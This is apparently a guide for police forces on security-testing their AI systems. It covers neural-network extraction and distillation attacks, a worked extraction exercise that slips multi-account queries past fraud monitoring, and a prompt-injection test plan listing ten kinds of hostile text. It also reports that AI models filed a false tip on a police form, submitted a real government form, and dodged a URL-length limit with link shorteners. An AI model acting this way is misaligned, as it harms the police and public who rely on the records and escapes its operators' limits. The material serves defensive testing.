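Most of this research concerns ReLU networks, in which a neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, and zero otherwise. The output therefore has a kink where the total crosses zero. For example, a network with one neuron might compute 3 × max(0, 2x − 4), which is flat until x reaches 2 and then climbs with a slope of 6. An attacker who finds the kink and measures the slope can write down 6 × max(0, x − 2), which is the same function. The attacker can't recover the original numbers, because both versions give the same output for every input, but doesn't need them to copy the network. In a larger network, the attacker works out which kinks belong to which neuron, uses them to recover the first layer, then removes that layer's effect and starts on the next.

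Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) began the modern line of work with a method that uses a network's raw outputs, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of neurons. Canales-Martínez and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, eliminated this exponential growth and applied their techniques to a network with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters. However, according to *Navigating the Deep* (2025), earlier methods could barely get past the third layer when extracting a whole network. That paper's method recovered almost all the weights of eight-layer networks, but these had only eight neurons per layer, and the copy was very accurate on 73% of the input space.

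Police software seldom shows raw outputs, so attacks that need only the final label are more relevant. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first such attack, but one step took exponential effort. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) presented a faster method, but its tests of that step on trained networks relied on the networks' internal states, which a real attacker can't see. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) concluded that the faster method doesn't always run in polynomial time. A single neuron that is almost always switched on can block the attack, and finding an input at which it switches gets exponentially harder with depth.

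In a September 2026 paper, Ito and colleagues copied trained networks from start to finish using labels alone. In another paper that month, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues used raw outputs but didn't need to know the size of any hidden layer. They guess a size, run part of the attack and look for errors that show the guess is wrong. If the guess is three too high, for example, the weights they recover for the next layer end in exactly three zeros.

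| Method | What the attacker sees | Network | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | Raw outputs, layer sizes known | 40 inputs, hidden layers of 20, 10 and 10 | 300,000 |
| Shen and colleagues | Raw outputs, layer sizes unknown | The same | 280,000 |
| Shen and colleagues | Raw outputs, layer sizes unknown | 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 | 8.4 million |
| Ito and colleagues | Labels only, layer sizes known | 784 inputs, four hidden layers of 16 | 5.3 billion |
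| Ito and colleagues | Labels only, layer sizes known | 784 inputs, six hidden layers of 16 | 106 billion |

Hiding the layer sizes barely changed the number of queries needed, at least with the faster of Shen and colleagues' two methods, but hiding the scores increased it enormously. The four-layer network has about 13,500 parameters, a quarter as many as the network with two layers of 64, yet extracting it took over 600 times as many queries. At 1,000 queries a second, extraction would take two months for the four-layer network and more than three years for the six-layer network.

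On random noise, the copies made by Ito and colleagues agreed with the original networks more than 98% of the time. The networks were trained to sort pictures of digits and clothes, and agreement on such pictures might be higher or lower. The attack also assumes that the attacker can send any numbers as input and that the network calculates very precisely.

Face recognition models typically have tens of millions of parameters and a different structure, but this may not protect them from exact extraction forever. Shen and colleagues cite two papers from the CRYPTO conference in August 2026 on convolutional networks (a common design for images) and on other kinds of neuron. For now, a force should treat exact extraction as realistic for small scoring models. For a face search or a language model, the practical threat is that an attacker copies the model's behaviour.

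### Copying on a commercial scale

Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and AI companies routinely do it with their own models. During 2026, Anthropic accused several Chinese companies of distilling its model Claude without permission. The figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), and from a letter to two US senators described in Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*.

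| Accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
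| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Not stated |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their figures can't be added together. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) also names these four, along with two more. It covers models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as well.

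The second row is the most useful for a police force. The 28.8 million exchanges across 25,000 accounts over 45 days average about 26 per account per day, which a busy office worker might manage. A limit on each account would have had to be impractically low to stop the extraction. Banning one pool of accounts at a time doesn't work well either. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba's traffic quickly moved to another pool.

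Linking the accounts works better. Anthropic linked DeepSeek's accounts through shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing. By October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new measures had cut the data harvested by about 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* gives a false positive rate below 0.1%. According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, the company sometimes bans accounts within two hours of a campaign's start. It has also restricted who can retrieve the model's written-out reasoning, which is the most valuable material for anyone copying the model. KultureGeek adds that the drop doesn't show whether the attackers have moved to other providers.

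One recommended defence is wrong for the police. The three agencies advise companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, and Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that providers can switch suspects to a weaker model without telling them. If a face search vendor mistakenly did this to a detective, the detective would get a worse candidate list and have no way to know. The contract should require the vendor to block suspicious accounts openly and never degrade their results.

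### A worked example

At Ashmere, the vendor supplies a test copy of the system with 90,000 synthetic faces. The team acts as a contractor who has an ordinary login, a good home computer and an open face recognition model from the internet. It tries to copy the system's model before it tests the alarms, because the attempt shows how many answers an attacker needs, and the alarms must stop the attacker before that point.

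The team submits 10,000 synthetic photos and trains the open model to reproduce the answers. It repeats the training with fewer answers and with less detail in each. Then it measures fidelity as the share of 2,000 new photos for which the copy and the original rank the same person first.

To find out what the copy enables, the team adds glasses, hats and makeup to 200 photos until the copy no longer finds the right person. It submits each altered photo to the twin once and counts how many the original misses too. With invented figures, the results might be:

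| Answers used in training | Same top candidate | Disguises that also beat the original (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| None (open model as downloaded) | 78% | 38 |
| 1,000 ranked lists with scores | 80% | 41 |
| 10,000 top candidates without scores | 82% | 45 |
| 10,000 ranked lists without scores | 86% | 58 |
| 10,000 ranked lists with scores | 91% | 84 |

Reporting only the 91% agreement would mislead readers, because the attacker gets 78% without extracting anything. Two competent face models agree on most easy photos. The last column is more worrying, since 10,000 detailed answers more than doubled the number of disguises that worked. Differences of three or seven disguises could easily be due to chance. The disguises were also digital, and real glasses under street lighting would probably work less often.

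Hiding the scores would bring the 84 down to 58. But analysts use the scores to recognise weak candidates, and without that information they might send officers to more innocent people's homes. Ashmere could instead show broad bands such as "strong" and "weak", then repeat the test to see how much this hinders the attacker and whether analysts still make good decisions.

Since 1,000 answers barely improved on the open model, the team sets that as the pass mark for detection. It then tries to collect 10,000 answers in three ways, with the vendor's fraud monitoring switched on:

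- One login sends a search every second. The vendor blocks it after 40 minutes, when it has 2,400 answers.
- Ten logins make 100 searches a day each. The vendor blocks them at the end of the third day, when they have 3,000 answers.
- Fifty logins, set up to look like staff of different departments, make 20 searches a day each. They have all 10,000 answers in ten days, and nobody notices.

All three are failures, and the slowest attack does best. Testers should time each attack until somebody blocks the accounts, because an alarm doesn't stop an attack if nobody is there to respond.

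Ashmere's analysts each make about 15 searches a day, and 45 on their busiest day. A daily limit of 60 per login wouldn't inconvenience them, and it would hold the first attack to 60 answers a day. It wouldn't stop the third attack, which uses fifty logins. Only the vendor can see all fifty, so it has to look for similar photos, shared devices and coordinated timing across departments. The team should also check whether the software accepts the same case number for a thousand searches.

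The agencies' warning signs include round-the-clock use and new accounts that immediately reach their limits. An attacker who has read the advisory will avoid both. After the first round, the vendor should show the team its detection rules and let it try again, adapting its attack to them. After the test, the copied model, the saved answers and the successful disguises should be listed on the register of test data until the team destroys them.

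Query limits protect only a model that stays on a server. Someone who steals a street camera may get the plate-reading model inside it without querying it, unless encryption prevents it.

### The search tool that reporters reconstructed

In August 2026, WIRED reporters Dhruv Mehrotra and Dell Cameron described a Flock tool that lets police search for people and vehicles by how they move, without a plate number or a name. The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people* explains that the reporters reconstructed the tool from files exposed through Flock's own login pages. The files contained prompts, search forms and intended workflows, but not the model's underlying instructions or the checks on Flock's servers. Flock says the tool is still in testing.

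TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* covers what appears to be a separate reconstruction by WIRED, based on code that Flock sends to officers' browsers. The reconstruction showed that the tool has free-text video search and a watch list that monitors part of a city until someone matching a description appears, such as a person in scrubs. The software blocks some search terms related to race, ethnicity and religion.

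The reporters learned what the product does and how officers use it, but neither reconstruction copied a model. They obtained no parameters and nothing that could rank a photograph, so there is no copy whose fidelity could be measured against the original. Query limits wouldn't have stopped them, because a browser has to receive code before it can run it, and anyone with access to the browser can read that code.

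A force should therefore test this separately, which takes little effort. The team logs in with an ordinary account, saves everything the browser receives, and looks for passwords, unreleased features and instructions that belong on the server. It should then check on the twin whether each restriction still works when a request bypasses the official screen. If the list of blocked terms existed only in the browser, an officer with some technical skill could still search for them. The published code doesn't show whether Flock's servers also check.

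TechRadar also reports that officers can rate search results and that the software uses the ratings to refine what it shows. The rating button is therefore a way to write data into the system, and a team should include it in its poisoning tests.

### Secrecy, defendants and the public

Vendors often treat their models as trade secrets. The worked example gives some support for this, because a better copy of the model made it easier to evade the police. But someone arrested after a face search has good reason to ask how often the software is wrong and who else was on the list of possible matches.

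American courts have ruled differently on such requests. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court gave defence experts access to the source code of a DNA-analysis program under a protective order, which restricts who may see the code and how they may use it. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), the state's appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a defendant information about the face search that led police to him, including error rates. Wisconsin's Supreme Court, by contrast, allowed a judge in *State v. Loomis* (2016) to consider a proprietary risk score at sentencing, provided that the score came with written warnings.

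Defence experts rarely need the model's parameters. They need to know which version of the software ran, to see the probe image as the police edited it and the full candidate list with scores, and to run some of their own searches on the same version. Vendors may object that this access would let an expert copy the model. An extraction test can show whether that risk is serious. If 1,000 answers barely improve a copy, 200 supervised searches are very unlikely to let a defence expert reproduce the model. The expert can search against synthetic photos, so that nobody else's booking photo ends up in the case file.

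The argument for keeping a product's functions secret is much weaker. Knowing that a model accepts free-text searches isn't enough to copy it, and a city council needs to know about a watch list feature before deciding whether to buy one. The argument for keeping a model's architecture secret falls in between. Shen and colleagues showed that hiding the architecture gives small networks little protection, but nobody has shown the same for the large models used in face search.

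The case for secrecy is strongest for the model's parameters, because a vendor can't take them back once they are public, and anyone who had them could calculate disguises without querying the system. These risks support keeping the parameters off the internet, but they are a poor reason to refuse access to an independent examiner who works on the vendor's premises under a protective order.

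## Testing for prompt injection

Prompt injection may take only one sentence from an outsider, whereas data poisoning requires access to the model's data and model extraction requires a login and a large number of queries. Testers therefore start by finding every place where text from outsiders reaches a language model, and then measure what that text can make the model do.

### Why models mix up instructions and data

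Web developers have faced a similar-looking problem since the 1990s. Websites send commands to their databases in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection attack, someone types SQL into a box meant for, say, a surname. A badly written website pastes it into its own command, and the database runs the result. Developers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the surname separately. The database interprets the command before it processes the surname, so nothing typed in the box can change the command.

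A language model receives instructions and data in the same text, with no separate slot for data such as a surname. Ashmere's tip tool joins the vendor's instructions, the new tip and up to ten old tips into one long text, then splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model predicts the next token from everything before it, adds that token to the text, and repeats this until the summary is finished. A heading such as "the tip starts here" is also made of tokens, so it can't enforce a boundary between the tip and the instructions. Training can make a model much more likely to follow the vendor's instructions than the tipster's, but it can't guarantee this.

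In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. Prompt injection is closer to a "confused deputy" attack, in which an outsider tricks a program into using its special access on their behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and advises organisations to limit the damage that a confused model can do. An organisation that can't tolerate the remaining risk may have to do the job without a language model.

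After a developer has tried to fix prompt injection, a retest can therefore only measure how often attacks still work. The tester can't confirm the fix by reading the code, as they could with an SQL injection flaw.

The Center for Internet Security, an American nonprofit, judged in *Prompt Injections* (2026) that the threat to state and local governments is probably growing, because they have widely adopted generative AI tools and attackers are already trying prompt injection. In a survey of 51 state and territorial technology chiefs, 82% said employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*.

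OWASP has ranked prompt injection first among threats to language-model applications for three years running, even though recorded incidents are fairly rare, according to SC Media's *Prompt injection remains top LLM threat, OWASP report finds*. Attacks may be rare, but some may also go unrecorded, because nobody has much reason to record an incident when a suspect gets one fact dropped from a police summary.

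### How strangers' words reach police models

Outsiders can reach a police language model through at least six channels:

- **Speech near a body camera.** Anyone within earshot can contribute, including a television. The words have to survive transcription before the model sees them.
- **Seized phones and documents.** A suspect can prepare a file months before an arrest. Phones also hold thousands of messages from other people, and police want software to summarise them precisely because nobody has time to read them all.
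- **Tip forms.** The sender can be anonymous, can write at length and can try again tomorrow.
- **Emails.** Software may read attachments, old replies and hidden text that the officer's screen doesn't show.
- **Web pages.** If the software opens links, the owner of a page can change it after an officer has checked it.
- **Text visible in images.** This could be a screenshot, a poster or a slogan on a T-shirt.

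Whether text shown to the camera can reach the model depends on the product. The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) reports that Draft One works from body-camera audio, while a cheaper rival, Code Four, also uses the video. A force that switches from Draft One to Code Four may get fuller reports, but the switch may also let people inject prompts by holding a handwritten sign up to the camera.

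The Center for Internet Security warns about prompt injection through documents, emails and websites. A search found no published test that used spoken instructions recorded by a police body camera or instructions planted on a seized phone, so a team will have to design those tests largely from scratch.

### Two accidents that show open channels

The story of a Utah police report in which an officer turned into a frog has two versions. In December 2025, Heber City police sergeant Keel told FOX 13, a local television station, that the department's report-writing software had picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. The station's *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* first reported this version, and national outlets then repeated it.

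But Heber City's police chief, Parker Sever, had already told the city council a very similar story in late October. The Park Record reported that he had heard it from a son-in-law who works for police in West Jordan, another Utah city. In his version, the film was *Harry Potter*, and the report also included a magic book that granted wishes. Heber City didn't begin its trial of the software until early November, so West Jordan seems the more likely source.

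In both versions, nobody was attacking the system, and the frog was easy to spot. An attacker would choose something less noticeable, such as a remark about who threw the first punch.

In the second accident, an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Anderson (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Late on 18 July 2026, the model filled in the site's tip form, claiming to remember someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page.

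The page described no suspect, and the model left the optional name and contact fields blank, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The model's instructions prohibited logging in or entering personal data but not submitting forms.

A spam filter caught the tip, and homicide investigators never received it. That is only partly reassuring, because The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* notes that officials did not explain why the filter flagged the tip. If it did so because the contact fields were blank, it might be keeping genuine anonymous tips from investigators. The police also didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, over eleven weeks later.

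The false tip contained no instructions for a model, so it wasn't prompt injection. But it shows that a program can put a plausible statement into police records without anyone deciding that it should. A person trying to fool the filter could presumably do so more effectively.

Anthropic also disclosed that an unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. If Ashmere's team uses an AI agent to send hostile tips to the test twin, the team should first cut off the agent's access to the live form.

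### Defining harm before writing attacks

Suppose Ashmere is trying out a case assistant. It reads body-camera transcripts, web tips, emails, photographs and files from seized phones, then writes a summary for the detective. It can also look up other cases and search plate records. It can't open web pages, so the five kinds of input it reads are the channels to test.

The team first decides which harmful outcomes it is looking for, and how it will recognise each one:

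| Harmful outcome | What the team prepares on the twin | When the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted fact | A case file in which a man threatens to kill his sister | The summary leaves out the threat |
| Invented fact | A case file that mentions no weapon | The summary states that the suspect had a gun |
| Leaked record | A marked, fictional informant in a different case | The informant's name appears in this summary |
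| Unauthorised search | A detective's request that needs no plate search | The log shows that the assistant ran one |

Without these definitions, testers tend to count any odd output as a success. If the team tried to make the summary omit the threat and it instead described the officer as a frog, the attack failed, but the team should still record the error.

A leak matters only if the summary reaches someone who shouldn't see the name. Here it might go to a neighbouring department, or to the defence along with the rest of the file. The team should therefore identify everyone who normally gets a copy.

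### Building the matrix

For each combination of channel and harmful outcome, the team writes ten versions of the hostile text. Changing a few words in one sentence ten times would be quicker, but it would test only one idea. Ashmere's team uses ten types:

- a plain order to the model
- a false claim to speak for the vendor or a supervisor
- an imitation of the system's own instructions
- a false notice that the case material has ended and a new task has begun
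- an order presented as the correction of an earlier mistake
- an order split between two places in the file
- an order in another language
- misspelt or encoded text
- text that people overlook but software reads
- a long passage that resembles computer code

The code-like passage is there because attackers increasingly use such passages and models mistake them for genuine instructions. Zico Kolter, chief scientist at the AI security company Gray Swan, warned of this in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

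Some types of injection need adapting to the channel. Tiny white print has no spoken equivalent, so for body-camera audio the team might use a quiet second voice. It should record actors through a spare camera, because typing the words straight into the transcript would skip the step most likely to garble them. On the seized phone, the team should place the hostile text among several thousand ordinary messages.

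The same input can produce different answers on different runs, and Lempinen and colleagues warn that this makes judgements from a single run arbitrary. The team therefore runs each text five times:

5 channels × 4 harmful outcomes × 10 versions × 5 repeats = 1,000 runs

The thousand runs contain only 200 different attack texts, so reporting them as a thousand separate attacks would make the result look more precise than it is.

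The team also needs clean runs, because language models drop facts and make things up even without an attack. It runs each of the 20 combinations ten more times, adding 200 runs, with harmless text of the same length in place of the hostile text.

### Scoring the runs

Each run gets up to four marks. Did the hostile text reach the model? Did the harmful outcome occur? Did any defence step in? Did the reviewing officer notice? With invented figures, and before Ashmere switches on any extra defences, the results might be:

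| Harmful outcome | Hostile runs in which it occurred | Clean runs in which it occurred | Cases the reviewer missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted fact | 48 of 250 (19%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 36 of 48 |
| Invented fact | 25 of 250 (10%) | 1 of 50 (2%) | 5 of 25 |
| Leaked record | 12 of 250 (5%) | 0 of 50 | 9 of 12 |
| Unauthorised search | 5 of 250 (2%) | 0 of 50 | 5 of 5 |

The harmful outcome occurred in 90 of the 1,000 hostile runs (9%), and the reviewer missed it in 55 of them. But roughly half of the omissions would probably have happened without the injection, since the assistant left out the threat in 10% of clean runs. Leaving out the threat in clean runs is a serious fault in itself, and defences against injection will not fix it.

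The first mark matters most for speech. Suppose the transcript contained the hostile words in only 110 of the 200 body-camera runs, and harm followed in 14 of those. The attack success rate for the channel is 7%, which looks quite low, but it is almost 13% among the runs in which the model received the words. A better microphone would therefore make this channel more dangerous without any change to the model.

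Scoring the attacks takes longer than running them. Some teams use a second language model as the judge, and the one Lempinen and colleagues built for their jailbreak tests was 92% accurate. A judge with that accuracy can overcount successful attacks when they are rare. If it erred 8% of the time on successes and failures alike, it would flag about 156 of Ashmere's 1,000 runs as successful when only 90 were, and it would miss about seven of those 90.

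Ashmere can avoid most of this. A simple program can check the summary for the informant's name and the log for a plate search, since neither check requires judgement. People then have to read only the 600 hostile and clean runs that concern omitted or invented facts, which takes 30 hours at three minutes each. Two people should read some of the same runs so the team can see how often they disagree.

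To find out what reviewers notice, the team gives detectives the 90 harmful summaries mixed with ordinary ones and keeps the assistant's original output for comparison. In these hypothetical results, the detectives did fairly well at spotting guns falsely added to the summaries and badly at spotting threats omitted from them. Real results may well show the same pattern, because a reader can question a claim in the summary but has to open the source material to discover an omission.

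Report drafting needs a different exercise, because the officer who reviews the draft was at the scene. The team should stage the incident with actors, send an officer to respond, and give that officer the altered draft at the end of a shift. A supervisor should read the same draft and be scored separately, because the supervisor wasn't at the scene. Sever told the Park Record that supervisors and the records department would catch faulty reports, but they may catch only absurd errors, such as a mention of frogs, and miss plausible ones.

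The search result is the worst of the four in that even a perfect reviewer couldn't have prevented the search, which happens before a detective reads the summary.

### How vulnerable current models are

The best commercial models have become much harder to attack, but some models that anyone can download are still very easy. The newest independent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which launched in December 2026. Gray Swan keeps its test material private so it stays out of models' training data. iAfrica gives results for three models, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds Moonshot's Kimi.

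| Model | Developer | Compromised within 15 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | 94.3% |

Anthropic's models came close behind Google's. OpenAI published its own figures for GPT-6 Sol in October. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but only 97.13% of indirect ones. The indirect figure matters more to police, and it means about one indirect attack in 35 worked.

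Buyers shouldn't rank these percentages against each other. Gray Swan counts a model as compromised if any of 15 attacks works. If each attack had the same, independent chance of working, a 94.3% rate over 15 attacks would mean about 17% per attack, and a 2.5% rate would mean about 0.17%. OpenAI used different attacks and tasks, and may have counted each attempt separately.

Low rates may not carry over to long, messy tasks either. The security company PromptArmor built a benchmark around realistic office work, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and reports successful attacks on models from every provider. *FrontierBreach*, the company's paper, describes the benchmark as the only one known to beat Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's 2.5% result has made that claim out of date, and PromptArmor has an interest in finding danger. It is still plausible that long tasks carry more risk than low rates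 suggest, and examining a phone with 3,000 messages is more like PromptArmor's tasks than like answering a short question.

A police force that wants to keep criminal justice information off other companies' servers may prefer to download a model and run it in its own building. But in these figures, the downloadable models were among the weakest against injection, so Ashmere would need much stronger defences around the model if it ran one itself.

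A police department should also ask which model a product uses now. Code Four cost about $30 per officer per month during Heber City's trial, and a product at that price may not run on the newest or most expensive model. The latest Gemini results in a brochure don't help if the product's summaries come from a model two years older.

### Model training

Training models to ignore instructions in the material they process has probably done more than anything else to reduce the success rate of prompt injection. In Anthropic's tests, adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, compared with 2.09% against the earlier Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026). Other changes may have contributed to this fivefold improvement, and nobody knows whether it would be as large for police reports.

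Training costs a police force almost nothing directly, because the developer does it. However, the force must retest the system afterwards, and it has no say in what the training covers.

### Filters

A filter scans incoming text and blocks whatever looks like an attack. David C warns against filters that search for known phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. The NCSC also advises distrusting any product whose seller promises to "stop" prompt injection.

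Filtering out instructions is a further problem for police, because instructions are often evidence. A witness may quote a suspect who told her to say that nothing happened. A filter that deleted the quote would remove evidence from an honest witness's statement, just as an attacker might.

Ashmere should therefore test a filter on ordinary tips that contain quoted orders, as well as on hostile ones. A filter that wrongly stopped just 1% of tips would hold back about 200 a year. The filter should send every tip it stops to an analyst who has time to read it, instead of to a spam folder. A search found no published measurement of how well any filter works on police material, so the force will have to produce its own.

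Marking untrusted text is related to filtering but takes less computing. The system might put special labels around the text or alter it in a way the model has learned to recognise. Microsoft researchers, whose work the NCSC cites, reported in 2024 that marking cut the success rate of attacks on GPT models of the time from over 50% to under 2%, though these attacks hadn't been designed to get round the marking. Marking is still worth having because it hardly slows the system down.

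### Restricted tools

David C thinks design matters more than trying to keep hostile text out, and cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes material from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who sends a tip has no right to search plate records, so the assistant shouldn't be able to search them while it is reading the tip.

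At Ashmere, this rule would have prevented all five unauthorised searches. Also removing the assistant's access to other cases would have prevented the 12 leaks. Neither measure would have prevented the 48 omissions or the 25 invented facts, because the assistant needs no privileges to write a misleading summary.

This would make the assistant less convenient. It could no longer match the car in a new tip to one in last month's burglary, which may be the main reason the detectives wanted the assistant. They would have to run that search themselves.

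Limits on what the assistant can do must be enforced outside the model. Anthropic restricted the length of web addresses that some of its tools would fetch, partly to block injection attacks, and several of its models got round the limit with free link-shortening services. Ashmere's plate database should itself refuse forbidden searches, whatever the assistant sends. To test this, the team has the assistant request a forbidden search directly, without an injection. If the database runs the search, the system is still vulnerable, even if the attack success rate on the hostile texts has fallen.

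An attacker usually needs several tries to get the wording right, so a run of refused searches from one case file may also reveal an attack before it works, provided someone reviews the refusals.

### Separating trusted and untrusted processing

A more ambitious design uses two models. The first reads the stranger's material but has no tools and can only fill in a form with fixed fields, such as a category, a date and a plate number. The second has the tools but receives only the form. A plate field limited to eight letters and digits leaves little room for an instruction.

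Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich, built a related system in 2025, and the NCSC recommends their work. The system completed 77% of the tasks in a standard set with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. The protection also took effort to build.

The guarantees cover the system's actions but not the accuracy of the form. An instruction in the tip could still make the first model choose the wrong category or copy down an innocent driver's plate. Designers also tend to add a free-text field for "other details", which detectives reasonably want. The second model then reads whatever the first one wrote there, which may include the stranger's instruction. The team should check the length and characters each field permits, then try to pass an instruction through the least restricted one.

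### Human approval

People can approve an action before it happens or text after the model has written it. Approving a plate search is fairly easy because the detective sees one plate and one reason. Approval works less well if the assistant asks 60 times a day, so the team should add some unjustified requests to a normal day's work and count how many the detective approves.

Approving a draft report takes more effort, which cuts into the time the software was bought to save. Sever told KPCW that Heber City officers can finish a report in about ten minutes when it could once take an hour (*Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing*, 2026). David Ferguson, who runs Utah's association of defence lawyers, is more worried about officers who find they can get by with spending 30 seconds on a report.

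Draft One has an optional setting that inserts obvious errors into every draft, and the officer can't continue without correcting them. The sheriff's office in Summit County, Utah, tried the product with six deputies for 90 days and considered this setting necessary. But the software saved much less time with the setting on, and the office decided not to pay for the software. Heber City had the setting off during its trial, and Sever hadn't known it existed.

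Summit County's experience is one small trial, but it suggests that some of the advertised time savings may come out of the time needed for the advertised human check. A force should measure both at the same time, with the settings it intends to use.

Planting obvious errors also trains officers to find obvious errors. Deleting a planted absurdity shows that a deputy had the draft open, but perhaps little else. Ashmere's team could instead remove an important fact, such as the threat against the sister, from a staged incident's draft and see whether the officer who heard it puts it back.

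## Testing encryption, signatures, logs and access rules

A team should also test the ordinary security around the AI, because an attacker with a stolen key or a working login doesn't need to fool a model. Anyone who can sign in to Ashmere's hot list as a sergeant can add a plate directly, and anyone who can edit the log can hide the entry afterwards. The order of the tests matters, because encryption fails if the key is stored next to the data, and a signature proves little if a thief can copy the signing key.

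| Check | What Ashmere's team does | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | Lists every key, what it opens and where it is | No key sits in code, a web page or readable storage |
| Stolen storage | Copies the storage of a camera that has been in service | The copy reveals no images |
| Signatures | Tries to load altered data and models on the test twin | The system refuses them and records the attempt |
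| Logs | Alters, deletes and rewrites entries on the twin | Somebody outside the system can detect every change |
| Access rules | Tries each action from each kind of account | The system allows what the written policy allows, and nothing else |

Flock Safety's cameras provide most of the public evidence, because researchers, hackers, reporters and the company itself have all published findings since 2025.

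### Where the keys are

A key is a secret number that software uses to unlock data, sign files or prove its identity to another service. Keys are safest in a chip or a separate service that uses them on request and never releases them. Developers sometimes write a key into the software itself (hardcoding), which gives the key to everyone who has a copy of the software. The FBI policy requires encryption for much criminal justice information, but an auditor who asks only whether the data is encrypted can easily miss a hardcoded key.

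Flock Safety's *Gunshot Detection and License Plate Reader Security Alert* (2025) lists flaws in the company's devices, including hardcoded credentials, a debugging interface left switched on, and code stored without encryption. The company rated the flaws low in severity, partly because an attacker would need to get hold of a device, and promised software updates and better factory settings.

Some keys work from anywhere. In November 2025, Joshua Michael told Flock about an exposed key to an outside company's map of customers' devices. Flock confirmed the problem, fixed it by December and saw no sign that anyone had misused the key. In September 2026, a website published the devices' names, types and locations as of December 2025. Flock told customers that the person who reported the key had also used it to take the data, and called this unlawful. The incident exposed no plate images, video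 or FBI data, according to the notice reproduced by van Pelt (2026) in *Flock now says it got hacked mere weeks before Bishop Fox arrived*.

Van Pelt, a critic of Flock, concludes that the company either never checked whether anyone had used the key or checked and missed it. The map company's logs may also not have recorded enough to tell. Jalopnik's *How Easy Is It To Hack Flock Cameras?* quotes a January 2026 post in which Flock said that no attacker had ever accessed customer data. Flock later said that somebody had done so in late 2025.

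The vendor therefore needs to find out how an exposed key was used as well as withdraw it. To test whether it can, a team creates a key that opens only synthetic records on the twin, leaves it where an outsider could find it, and downloads 40 records from outside. The team then reports the key as a researcher would and asks the vendor how it had been used. If the vendor can account for only 31 of the 40 downloads, it could not tell Ashmere everything a real thief had taken.

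### What a thief can read

Street cameras hang on poles, so someone will eventually steal one. With the vendor's permission, Ashmere's team takes down a camera that has been in use for a month and cuts the power as a thief would. A specialist copies the storage and sorts the data into what anyone can read, what can be decrypted with a key found on the camera, and what stays encrypted. The team also checks whether a key from one camera unlocks a second, because a thief could use a shared key to unlock any of the 60 cameras.

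Flock and its critics have argued since 2025 about what such a test would find. The security researcher Jon Gaines obtained a Flock camera and documented flaws that could give an intruder full control of it. The process took less than 30 seconds, according to a video by the YouTuber Benn Jordan that Jalopnik describes. Jordan also reported that the camera had saved pictures of him with no license plate in view, and that he did not need to decrypt anything.

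Flock Safety (2025) replied that an attacker would need both physical access and intimate knowledge of the hardware. In *Flock Safety Cybersecurity*, Castaldo (2026), the company's head of security, accepted the findings as legitimate but said that no customer had ever used this camera and that it had never received the normal updates. This objection is fair, and stronger than the first, because a camera that was never set up properly may lack protections that working ones have.

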